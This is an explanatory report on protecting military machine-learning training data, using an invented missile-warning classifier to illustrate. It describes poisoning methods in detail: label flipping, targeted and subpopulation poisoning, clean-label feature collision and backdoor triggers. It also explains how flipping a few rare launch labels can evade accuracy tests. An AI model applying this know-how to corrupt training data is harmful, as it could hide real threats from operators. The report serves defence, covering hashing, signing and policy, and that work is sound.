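# Provenance and Lineage Controls for Military Machine-Learning Training Data

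## How military training data is made and where it can be tampered with

Provenance and lineage controls let an organisation check where a machine-learning model's training data came from, who has handled it since, and whether anyone has changed it without permission. Provenance means the origin of an item of data and the person or system that produced it. Lineage means the documented chain of steps that turned the original data into a training set and the training set into a model. Armed forces have reason to want both because their models learn from large collections of examples, and an enemy who tampers with those examples can change how the models behave.

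Most of these models learn from records and labels. A record is one item of training data, for instance one infrared event seen by a satellite, with its time, place and other metadata. The label is the answer attached to the record, such as "launch" or "not a launch". During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the model's outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model's rule for identifying a launch comes from the records rather than from an engineer, so a person who changes enough records, or a well-chosen few, changes what the model classifies as a launch.

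Deliberate tampering of this kind is called data poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 2026) treats data corruption as a possible military strategy, since armed forces now rely on AI systems for decisions as serious as targeting.

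### Missile warning and the example used throughout

Early-warning satellites, such as those in the US Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. The sensors also detect many other heat sources, including explosions. According to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US Air Force tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014 and had tracked more than 7,000 in 2015 by August.

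The Space Force has publicly tried to use machine learning to sort missile launches from false alarms. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply five or six real events a month. The project, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, had a budget of $5.4 million. Its algorithms learn from operational logs and weigh dozens of features of a track, such as motion, speed and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80% and discarded no real event. If the study's tracks came in the operational ratio, only about 80 of them were real, and the result is weaker evidence than it sounds.

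The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, but there seems to be no public word on whether it did. Accounts of the software's role differ slightly. Sodders said the aim was to show operators fewer false events. Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) reports that, according to a director at Northrop Grumman, which is building the software, the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator, who makes the decision. The difference matters for poisoning because a corrupted model that only advises can mislead an operator, while one that filters can keep a launch off the screen.

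More automation may follow. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has asked companies for software that combines live video, radar, satellite imagery and intelligence reports into a picture of missile and space threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the unit wants alerts within five seconds of the data's arrival, to support human analysts or "automated workflows".

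None of these programmes has published the make-up of its training data, so the example in the following pages is invented. In the example, a missile-warning classifier learns to sort events into "launch" and "not a launch" from 200,000 records drawn from four sources.

| Source (invented) | Real launches | Other real events | Simulated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own satellite archive | 1,500 | 30,000 | 0 |
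| An allied country's archive | 500 | 8,000 | 0 |
| A commercial supplier of satellite data | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| A contractor's simulator | 0 | 0 | 150,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 150,000 |

The other real events include fires, explosions, and sun glint off cloud or water. The simulated records mix launches with such events. At five or six a month, 2,000 real launches would take about thirty years to collect, though a single war could shorten that considerably. A programme would simulate data because real launches are so scarce.

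### From sensor to trained model

Ground software joins sensor readings into tracks, which are stored in the service's own archive. The archive's administrators can edit, add or delete tracks, and so can an intruder who has stolen their credentials. A foreign power can also tamper with the data without access to any computer, because it controls part of what the satellite observes. If it tests missiles with an odd burn profile, or lights fires that imitate one, the archive will store the resulting tracks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a closely similar attack on industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on the plant's recent signals. An attacker who mimics the signals of corrupted sensors during that period can train the detector to miss the real attack later.

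Simulated records have a different weak point, which is the simulator's configuration file. An engineer sets the exhaust plume's brightness, the burn time and the background for each missile type, and the simulator uses these settings to produce thousands of records. One wrong number in the file alters every simulated launch of that type without anyone editing the records themselves. Because the error is the same in all of them, no record stands out when compared with the others.

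Bought or shared data can be tampered with before delivery. An employee of the supplier, or an intruder in its network, can change files before the service first sees them, leaving it with no earlier version to compare. Militaries still have a strong incentive to use outside data. In the text reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, Bresnick and Probasco note that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which pushes militaries to combine their own sensor and intelligence data with commercial and open sources.

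Ingestion then brings all four sources into one system. Scripts convert file formats, correct for each sensor's calibration, and remove duplicates and faulty records. Data engineers write these scripts, and anyone who can edit them can change values or drop records in bulk. The NIST definition of poisoning refers to inserting and modifying data, but deleting data also changes what a model learns. For example, a filter that discards very short burns as "sensor faults" would remove a class of small missiles from the training set without falsifying any of the remaining records.

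Labelling often involves more people than any other step, and many of them may work for contractors. In September 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US military and intelligence agencies, sought bids for a labelling contract called Sequoia. NGA (2024) set a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years and called it the agency's largest data-labelling effort to date. The work supports Maven, the programme that uses AI to find objects of interest in imagery. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the contract went to a startup, Enabled Intelligence, so a private company's staff supply training labels for at least one large military programme. Labelling arrangements for missile warning are not public, but labels can be tampered with in much the same ways anywhere. An annotator can mislabel records one at a time, a supervisor can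 reword the instructions so that honest annotators mislabel a whole category, and someone with bulk-edit rights can change thousands of labels in one command. Where an older model proposes labels for people to confirm, any errors that reviewers miss pass to the next model.

Augmentation then produces altered copies of scarce records, for instance with added noise or a shifted background, to give the model more varied training data. The 200,000 records in the example are counted before this step. If the software makes ten variants of each real launch, it copies any false label to all ten. Whoever maintains the augmentation code can also add something to the copies that was not in any source record, such as a faint mark.

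During assembly, an engineer chooses which records go into a version of the training set, how much weight each group gets, and which records to hold back for testing. Someone can use these seemingly administrative choices to leave out inconvenient records, include the same poisoned record many times, or keep suspicious records out of the test set.

Finally, a training job reads the finished dataset and produces a model. The people who run the job can point it at a different file, change the training code, or edit the model's parameters afterwards. They may not work for the armed forces. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train versions of their models on classified data inside accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company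 staff would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. Requiring clearance reduces the number of people who could tamper, but it does not stop a cleared person from doing so.

The Northrop director told Defense News that when other countries modify their weapons or build new ones, the developers have to add those weapons to the training. Each time, they repeat every step above with new data.

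### The classes of poisoning and the access each needs

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker tries to degrade the model on everything until it is useless. The simplest method is label flipping, or giving records the wrong label. It requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker may have to mislabel a large percentage of the training set. In the example, that would mean changing tens of thousands of labels, which requires bulk-edit rights, control of the simulator, or the ability to alter the ingestion scripts. An attacker who knows the model and the data can use an optimisation procedure to compute more damaging records, and so needs fewer of them. An attacker without that knowledge can build a substitute model, craft records against it, and hope they also damage the real one.

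Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on a small number of chosen cases while leaving it good at nearly everything else. An attacker who can set labels can do this easily by inserting several records that resemble the chosen case, each with the wrong label, so that the model learns the wrong answer. A wider version, subpopulation poisoning, targets every case that shares some features, such as all launches of one missile type from one region. It requires little knowledge of the model and few poisoned records if the group is small, though the number needed grows with the size of the group.

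An attacker who doesn't control the labels can still try clean-label poisoning, in which every altered record carries a label that looks correct. In one method, feature collision, the attacker takes a record of a fire, rightly labelled "not a launch", and slightly adjusts its pixel values. A person still sees a fire, but the model's internal representation of it is now close to that of the launch the attacker wants to hide. Roughly speaking, training then pushes the model towards classifying everything near that point, including the launch, as "not a launch". This method suits an outside supplier whose data someone else labels. Researchers have tested such targeted attacks almost entirely on images. The taxonomy counts infrared imagery as an image type, so the method could apply to a model that reads raw infrared frames. It is less clear that it would work on a model that reads a table of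 speeds and altitudes, as the Space Force's project appears to do. For tables, the subpopulation attack uses flipped labels instead.

Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. The attacker normally has to get the trigger into the training data and later in front of the sensor. For missile warning, the trigger would have to be something a rocket can do, perhaps a particular flicker in the first seconds of the burn. In face-recognition systems, researchers have set off backdoors with ordinary sunglasses and earrings. Clean-label backdoors, which leave the training labels correct, typically need more poisoned records. An attacker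 who controls the training code can also install a backdoor through it, most easily when the developer has outsourced the training.

The taxonomy also includes model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the trained model directly. This attack occurs at the last step of the pipeline, and even a flawless dataset does not protect against it.

### Why accuracy figures catch some attacks and miss others

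Availability attacks are usually easy to notice, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, because they cause a large drop in the measures that developers already watch. The other classes of attack may not cause such a drop. Suppose the programme in the example holds back a further 5,000 real records for testing, made up of 200 launches and 4,800 other events, and a clean model classifies 99% of them correctly. An availability attack that lowers this to 94% adds 250 errors, enough that developers would investigate.

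Suppose the attacker targets a single new missile type that accounts for 2% of real launches. The training set holds 40 records of it and the test set holds 4. If the poisoned model misses all four, accuracy falls from 99.00% to 98.92%. Retraining on identical data with a different random starting point could change accuracy by that much. Recall, the share of real launches that the model finds, falls by two percentage points, and a tester who broke the results down by missile type would see four misses out of four. These effects are visible only if the test labels are correct. If the attacker flipped the labels before the dataset was assembled, the test records of this type are also labeled "not a launch", and each miss counts as a correct answer. A backdoor may not affect the test results, because no test record contains the trigger.

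Labels on real launches have a large influence on the model because there are so few of them. The 40 flipped labels are 0.02% of the training set, but they cover all the real sensor data the model has on that missile. A false label on one of the 48,000 fires and glints is largely offset by the many similar records with true labels, while a false label on one of the 40 launches has at most 39 others to offset it. Developers often increase the influence of launch labels on purpose. Training minimises a weighted sum of errors, Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of record i. If every record has the same weight, the 2,000 launches contribute 1% of the sum, so errors on them have little effect on the total. To make real launches as a group count as much as the other real events as a group, the developer has to give each launch 24 times the weight (48,000 ÷ 2,000), or 75 times to match the simulated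 records. An attacker who can change only a few labels would therefore choose those on real launches.

Simulated launches dilute the effect of the flipped labels somewhat. If the simulator models the new missile well, its records help the classifier identify the missile correctly, and 40 flipped labels may not be enough to cause a misclassification. But the simulator is likely to be least accurate for missiles that few sensors have recorded.

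### Whether anyone has done it

As of autumn 2026, no government or armed force appears to have publicly confirmed that a military training set was poisoned. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list are civilian. In 2016, users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware service VirusTotal to make it misclassify the family. Overviews written for a defence audience add little. ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, cites laboratory demonstrations and the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and accounts that tried to get chatbots to repeat propaganda. Its battlefield example, in which an adversary manipulates how enemy vehicles look in training images, is hypothetical.

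How reassuring this should be is debatable. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires some control over the training process, and military pipelines are more closed than a public chatbot. But a victim would probably classify the incident, and a successful targeted attack goes unnoticed. All three civilian cases also depended on models that kept learning from new data after release. A missile-warning model that its developers update for each new weapon gives attackers a similar opportunity, though a slower one.

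### Intact, authentic and wrong

A record's integrity, authenticity and truth are easy to confuse. Integrity means that the record has not changed since a stated time. Authenticity means that it comes from the person or system named as its source. Truth means that its label matches what happened.

In one record from the invented archive, a satellite registers a brief flash through broken cloud at dawn. The flash is a short-range missile, but cloud hides most of its burn, and the analyst on duty judges it to be sun glint. She labels it "not a launch" and signs the entry with her digital key. The archive computes a hash, a short value that would change if any bit of the record changed. Two years later an engineer pulls the record into the training set and runs the checks. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so the record has integrity and the label is authentically hers. The label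 is still wrong, and the model learns to treat this launch as something else.

Only evidence from outside the record, such as a radar track of the same object or a later intelligence report about the test, could expose the error. An analyst paid by a foreign intelligence service could have produced an identical record, and so could an honest and competent analyst whom the other side had deceived by staging the event. Conversely, if a colleague later corrects the label without logging the change, the record becomes true, but the hash no longer matches and the signature no longer verifies.

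## What official documents ask for

Cyber agencies in the United States and allied countries advise organisations to hash and sign their training data, but a military programme does not have to follow this advice. In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) to write security rules for its AI systems. Those rules bind a contractor only once the department puts them into contracts. The manager of the missile-warning programme in the example therefore has to sort the documents into advice, law and contract terms before deciding how to act on them.

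### Advice from the cyber agencies and NIST

The most detailed advice is *AI Data Security*, which six American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies issued jointly in May 2025. The edition from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2025) lists defence industrial base companies and owners of national security systems among its intended readers. National security systems are roughly the US government systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence missions. The intended readers therefore include the missile-warning programme and its contractors.

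A large part of the guidance deals with data scraped from the web. An attacker can buy an expired web address that a dataset still points to, in some cases for as little as $60, and put different content there. This attack doesn't work on a satellite archive, but the agencies also set out ten general practices that apply to any training data. The first three concern provenance, hashing and signing.

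On provenance, the agencies recommend using authoritative sources wherever possible and logging the path that data takes through the system. The log should sit in a signed database with an append-only ledger, where people can add entries but cannot remove or alter old ones without detection, so that no single party can manipulate the data unnoticed. The agencies also recommend hashes to detect changes during storage and transport. The data's owner should sign the original version, and whoever changes it later should sign the revision, using signature methods that could withstand a quantum computer. If these recommendations were followed, a supervisor in the example who relabelled 40 launches would leave her signature on the new versions, and the old labels would remain in the ledger.

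The agencies treat augmentation the same way. When a developer keeps an altered copy of a record, the copy should go into the database as a new entry with its changes documented. Storing ten variants of each of the 2,000 real launches would therefore add 20,000 entries. The agencies want the database to be append-only "where feasible", since owners sometimes need to delete old material. They also want developers to check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails.

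The agencies say buyers should check outside data for malicious or inaccurate material before ingesting it, and sign the dataset when it arrives. They add that buyers should "strongly consider" requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data is free from known compromised material. This certification is weak because it covers only known compromises, so a supplier could sign it in good faith even if an intruder had altered its archive without being detected.

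The joint guidance recommends these practices but has no compliance deadline, inspection regime or penalty. A programme manager can still make the practices binding on a contractor by copying them into the contract.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is also voluntary. It places provenance and integrity protection after sanitisation, in which developers look for and remove suspicious records. The order matters because a signature also preserves errors, as with the missile that the analyst signed off as sun glint, and people may take a passed check as a sign that the data is good.

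However, if nobody hashes the records until they have been cleaned, an intruder can alter them before sanitisation, or a faulty cleaning script can alter them during it, without causing a mismatch. The programme can follow both documents by signing the data on arrival, cleaning it, and signing the result as a new version. Investigators can then compare the two versions to see what the cleaning changed, and the training job accepts only the cleaned one.

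### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets US defence policy, took effect on 18 December 2025. Two of its sections deal with AI security. Both require the Secretary of Defense to write the policy and contract clauses that will bind everyone else.

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning. The policy must address malicious code hidden in saved model files, model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in a model's input), model extraction (copying a model by querying it), jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. Data poisoning is not listed, but the department could still cover it because the list is not exhaustive and poisoned data from a supplier is a supply-chain attack. The policy must also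 set standards for testing and auditing that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

The Congressional Research Service's summary, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), lists data poisoning among the risks in section 1512, but the term appears in section 1513 of the enacted text.

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) deals more directly with training data. It requires a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must address insider threats in the department's workforce, data poisoning in the supply chain, and tampering by adversaries. Congress defined the covered technology to include all components involved in developing a system, and it named development data, source code, model parameters and evaluation software,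 so the framework covers the data as well as the finished model.

The secretary must then amend the department's procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors who develop, deploy, store or host such systems follow the framework. In the example, this would cover the contractor that runs the simulator and probably any company that labels records. It is less clear whether it would cover the commercial data supplier, which sells satellite tracks and may not know which model they will train. The allied country has no such contract. Departmental policy, rather than a contract clause, would have to govern the military staff who run the service's own archive, which holds three-quarters of the real launches.

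It is also uncertain how strict the framework would be for missile warning. Congress told the secretary to prioritise the most highly capable AI systems, and a classifier that sorts infrared tracks has modest capabilities compared with a large language model. But Congress also wanted security to be proportional to the damage that theft or tampering could do, which suggests strict rules for a system whose errors could hide a missile launch.

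Section 1512 required a policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and a report to the armed services committees on the department's current practices and gaps by 31 August. Section 1513 required only a status update by 16 June. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework itself or for the contract requirements. Neither section obliges the department to publish what it produces, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether it met the dates. A programme manager would have to ask the department which policy is in force.

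Other sections of the act may produce relevant rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including their security, and section 6601 directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Section 1531 amends a provision of the fiscal 2025 act, and Congress could likewise amend sections 1512 and 1513, so the programme manager should check the fiscal 2027 act for changes to them.

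### What contracts require, and the suspension of CMMC

Congress wanted the department to build the new framework, as far as feasible, on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department uses CMMC to check that defence contractors protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. In Phase I, contractors assess themselves. Phase II, which the department had scheduled for 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm and some to pass a government assessment.

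The Department of War suspended CMMC Phase II on 13 July 2026 and announced that a task force would review the whole programme within 60 days and recommend measures that favour speed and lower the barriers for small businesses. On 3 September the department turned the pause into a binding instruction. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that contracting officers must now remove third-party assessment requirements from open solicitations and existing contracts. Phase II was still on hold when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

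Its replacement is undecided. In July, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reported that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had promised to publish the task force's report. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's blog post that draws on the same outlet's reporting, says the options include a narrower restart of Phase II but the department had approved none of them.

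National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* explains that, during the suspension, contractors must still meet the department's clause on safeguarding defence information and reporting cyber incidents (DFARS 252.204-7012) and the security requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171. For now they mostly vouch for their own compliance instead of undergoing an outside check, though the government will carry out some assessments.

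National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* reports that programme managers may still require additional cybersecurity protections where law and regulation allow. The missile-warning manager therefore seems free to require provenance controls in a contract, such as hashes, signed revisions and supplier certificates, but not a suspended CMMC assessment.

Even a fully working CMMC would have done little against data poisoning, because the scheme exists mainly to keep information from leaking. Its access rules hinder an intruder in a labelling company's network, but an assessor would not check whether each dataset version had a signed manifest (the list of its records with their hashes). The scheme also does not apply to classified data, which probably includes much of a missile-warning archive.

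The suspension matters more for the AI framework that Congress wanted to add to CMMC. The department now has to extend a scheme that it is also rewriting. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to the defence act for fiscal 2020 and note that it took effect only in late 2025. If the AI framework took as long, its requirements would reach contractors in about 2031.

### Orders from the president and the secretary

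National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 may lead to binding rules sooner. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026 to speed the adoption of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, he directed the Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the Office of Management and Budget to issue policy governing the use of AI in national security systems. The committee is the interagency body that sets security rules for those systems. A missile-warning network is almost certainly such a system, so the committee could require the programme to use the hashing and signing that the cyber agencies only recommend.

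The president also gave the Pentagon, the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to write a joint strategy that sets baseline AI security practices and to develop standard methods for testing AI systems. He asked for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the government relies on. The most obvious target is a supplier that restricts its own product, but a backdoor planted through training data can also degrade a system, and a broadly drafted clause might cover it.

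The department's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum on 9 January, puts much more weight on speed. The Secretary of War told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. He lists authorisations to operate (the security approvals a system needs before use), testing and certification among the things that can block progress.

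The board can waive departmental policies and requirements that a programme office has added on its own, and a provenance control would most likely start out as one of those. It cannot waive an act of Congress, and advice does not need a waiver. It is less clear whether the board could waive a clause written under section 1513, because the clause would be a regulation that a statute ordered the secretary to make.

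The secretary's orders on data also bear on provenance. He told the military services to deliver up-to-date catalogues of their data and gave the AI office authority to release any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. A catalogue is a sensible start for provenance, since no one can trace an unlisted dataset. But wider release also produces more copies, and without hashes users cannot quickly tell whether a copy still matches the original.

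### Which of the four controls the documents name

The controls discussed here are hashing and signing datasets, recording lineage, listing datasets in a bill of materials (a machine-readable list of components), and requiring two people for every label change. The NIST taxonomy mentions integrity protection and provenance only in general terms. The other documents compare as follows.

| Document | Whom it binds | Controls it names |
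|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2025 | Nobody | Hashing and signing; lineage |
| Section 1512 | The secretary, then the department through its policy | None |
| Section 1513 | The secretary, then contractors through new clauses | None |
| CMMC and existing clauses | Contractors | None for training data |
| Memorandum 11 | Federal agencies | None, in Mondaq's summary |
| January 2026 memorandum | The department | None |

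Separate guidance covers bills of materials. None of the documents in the table asks for two people to approve a label change. The closest is the agencies' advice that no single party should be able to manipulate data undetected. A ledger meets that aim by exposing a change afterwards, whereas a second reviewer would have to approve the change before it was made. Section 1513's requirement to address insider threats could lead the department to adopt a two-person rule. For now, a programme that wants one has to write it itself.

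### The dispute over speed

The secretary argues for speed on the grounds that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In his view, models improve so quickly that forces using versions months or years old give up an advantage. The argument has some merit in missile warning. When an adversary fields a new missile, developers have to retrain the classifier, and each week they spend on checks is another week in which operators rely on a model trained without data on that missile.

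Congress accepted part of this reasoning. In section 1513 it told the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks. The department's main complaint about CMMC was also its cost. MeriTalk reports that when the department announced the pause, it cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 with an outside assessor and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. A company that cannot afford this might not bid, and the armed forces would then go without what it would have built.

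These figures are open to question. One five-person company told the House subcommittee that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults. Hive Systems, citing a Federal News Network investigation, reports that many contractors who responded to the review complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information to protect. Much of this appears to be the cost of security measures that contracts already required. If so, suspending the outside assessment saves less than the department's figures suggest, unless companies also drop those measures.

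Davies criticised CMMC on different grounds, saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment only captures a company's state at one moment. Several of the experts in MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* warned that the threat continues while the programme is on hold, though most of them work for companies that sell security products. Davies's point is reasonable, but it supports provenance controls, because a training job that checks hashes and signatures on every run tests the data about to be used, regardless of when an assessor last visited the contractor.

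The case for assurance is strongest where an error would be hard to detect. Operators know when an update is late, but a model compromised by a targeted poisoning attack can pass its accuracy tests and reach every operator on schedule. A faster release process would deliver that model sooner. The secretary's memorandum does not address this risk separately. Its phrase "imperfect alignment" presumably refers to models that behave in ways their developers did not intend, which is a different problem from an enemy poisoning the training data.

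How much the two aims conflict depends on the control. A computer can hash 200,000 small records in minutes, so hashing would hardly delay a release. Human review takes longer, but a programme can limit it to the labels that matter most. If a second analyst spent 15 minutes on each of the 40 records of the new missile, the review would take ten hours. Reviewing all 50,000 real records at that pace would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of one person's work. The secretary's objection to a review that long would be hard to answer.

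The 30-day target for commercial models is harder to reconcile with the joint guidance. The department did not build those models and may know little about their training data. The cyber agencies advise buyers to obtain assurances from the developer about its data and sources, and to be cautious about using a model without them. A developer could certify its data before release, and checking the certificate need not take 30 days. But when quick delivery is a primary criterion for the purchase, a procurement officer will find it hard to insist on a certificate that the developer does not want to give.

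## Hashing and signing a dataset

A programme that follows the cyber agencies' advice would start by hashing and signing its datasets. People who later log a dataset's history, list it in a bill of materials or review its labels need to identify exactly which data they mean. Hashes and signatures let them do this reliably, and let anyone detect a change made after signing.

A hash function gives a value of the same length for any input. SHA-256, for instance, gives 32 bytes for either a single infrared event or an entire archive. A digital signature adds the identity of whoever approved the data. The signer computes it with a private key, which she keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024), the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence,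 because the signer cannot easily deny having made it.

### From records to a signed root

The programme first fixes a standard byte format, because the same record can be written as different bytes, which would give different hashes. One program may write a launch time as 04:10 UTC and another as seconds since 1970. Programs also differ in how they round brightness values and order the fields. The format therefore has to specify the field order, units, number of decimals and character encoding. It should also include the length of each field. Otherwise "12" followed by "3" gives the same bytes as "1" followed by "23", and someone could move data between fields without changing the hash.

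Software then hashes each record together with its label and metadata. In the missile-warning example, the input would include the track, the time, the satellite, the label, the annotator's identity and the version of the labelling instructions. It should also include the record's training weight and whether the record is in the training or test set, because an engineer can change what the model learns by changing these settings, without altering the sensor data.

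The manifest lists every record's identifier and hash. Its header gives the dataset's name and version, the record count, the hash function, and the hash of the previous version's manifest. For 200,000 records, the 32-byte hashes take up 6.4 megabytes.

Next, the software combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It joins the 200,000 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 100,000 new values. It repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. A change to any record changes the root. If a level has an odd number of values, one of them moves up unpaired. Each round halves the count, so a tree over n records has log₂ n levels above the record hashes, rounded up. For 200,000 records, log₂ n is about 17.6, so the tree has 18 levels.

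With the tree, someone can check one record without seeing the rest. Suppose the allied country wants to confirm that the programme used its track of a launch unaltered. The ally hashes its own copy of the record, and the programme supplies the neighbouring hash at each of the 18 levels. The ally joins its hash to the first neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this with the result and the next neighbouring hash. After 18 steps, it compares the final hash with the signed root. The proof takes 18 × 32 = 576 bytes, and the ally sees none of the 191,500 records that came from elsewhere. If the dataset doubled, the proof would grow by one hash.

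According to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), national security systems must use SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing. A SHA-384 hash is 48 bytes long, so the hashes in the manifest grow to 9.6 megabytes and the proof to 18 × 48 = 864 bytes.

A proof can leak a label because the neighbouring hash it includes at the lowest level belongs to another record. Someone who already has that record's sensor data and metadata could hash them with the label "launch", then with "not a launch", and see which result matches. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this, provided that the programme discloses the value only to people who may see the record. The software should also hash records and pairs of hashes differently, for instance by adding a different first byte to each, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a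 record.

A tree is worth building when someone has to check part of a dataset, as the ally does here. A training job that has the whole manifest does not need one, because it can check one signature on the manifest and then compare each record with the manifest.

The dataset's custodian then signs the root and the header together. Before each training run, software recomputes every hash from the data, rebuilds the root, checks the signature, and checks that the version is the one the programme meant to use. Without that last check, an intruder could substitute last year's dataset, which also has a valid signature. The software should also hash each record as the training job reads it, because someone could change the files after the first check.

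The earlier data is first signed, the less time there is for unnoticed changes. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry coalition that develops signed metadata for media files, treats a valid signature traceable to the sensing device as assurance against some malicious inputs. For satellites already in orbit, the ground station that receives the signal may be the earliest practical place to sign.

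### What an attacker would have to break

To alter a record after the custodian has signed the root, an attacker needs a changed record with the same hash as the original. A hash function has second-preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash as a given input. If the function is sound and its output has n bits, the attacker can only try variants until one matches, which takes about 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷ for SHA-256. An attacker willing to replace any one of the 200,000 records needs 200,000 times fewer attempts, which is still far more than any computer could make.

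Collision resistance, a stronger requirement, means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Because the attacker chooses both inputs, the search takes only about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts for an n-bit hash, or 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256. Collisions matter when the attacker produces the data. For example, an employee of the simulator contractor could prepare two versions of a simulated launch with the same hash, submit the accurate one for inspection, and swap in the false one after the custodian has signed. Cryptographers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a programme should reject any supplier's manifest that relies on them.

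The cyber agencies recommend "checksums and cryptographic hashes" in the same sentence of their joint guidance, published by ASD's ACSC, but the two offer very different protection. A simple checksum such as CRC-32 detects damage from a faulty disk or cable, but an attacker can easily make an altered file match the expected checksum.

Breaking a modern hash function is much harder than replacing an unsigned manifest, stealing a key or changing the data before anyone hashes it.

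### One signature or 200,000

The programme could sign every record instead of the root. Project Eleven's *ML-DSA*, an entry in a registry of quantum-resistant algorithms, lists a signature size of 4,627 bytes for ML-DSA-87, which is defined in NIST's standard. Signing all 200,000 records would therefore add about 925 megabytes. The elliptic-curve signatures common today take as little as 96 bytes for comparable use, which would add about 19 megabytes.

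| | Signature on every record | One signature on the root |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for signatures | 925 MB | 4,627 bytes |
| Data needed to check one record | 4,627 bytes | 5,491 bytes, including the proof |
| Data needed to check 40 records | 185,080 bytes | At most 39,187 bytes |
| Deleted or repeated records | Not detected | Detected |
| Who set a given label | Shown, if each annotator signs | Not shown |

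A signature on the root protects the dataset as a whole, which separate signatures on the records do not. If an engineer deletes the 40 records of the new missile type, the signatures on the other 199,960 remain valid. The signatures also remain valid if he includes one record fifty times or brings back an old version of it. Because the root signature covers the complete list, any of these changes would make the check fail. This is a better argument for signing only the root than saving storage, since 925 megabytes fits on any laptop.

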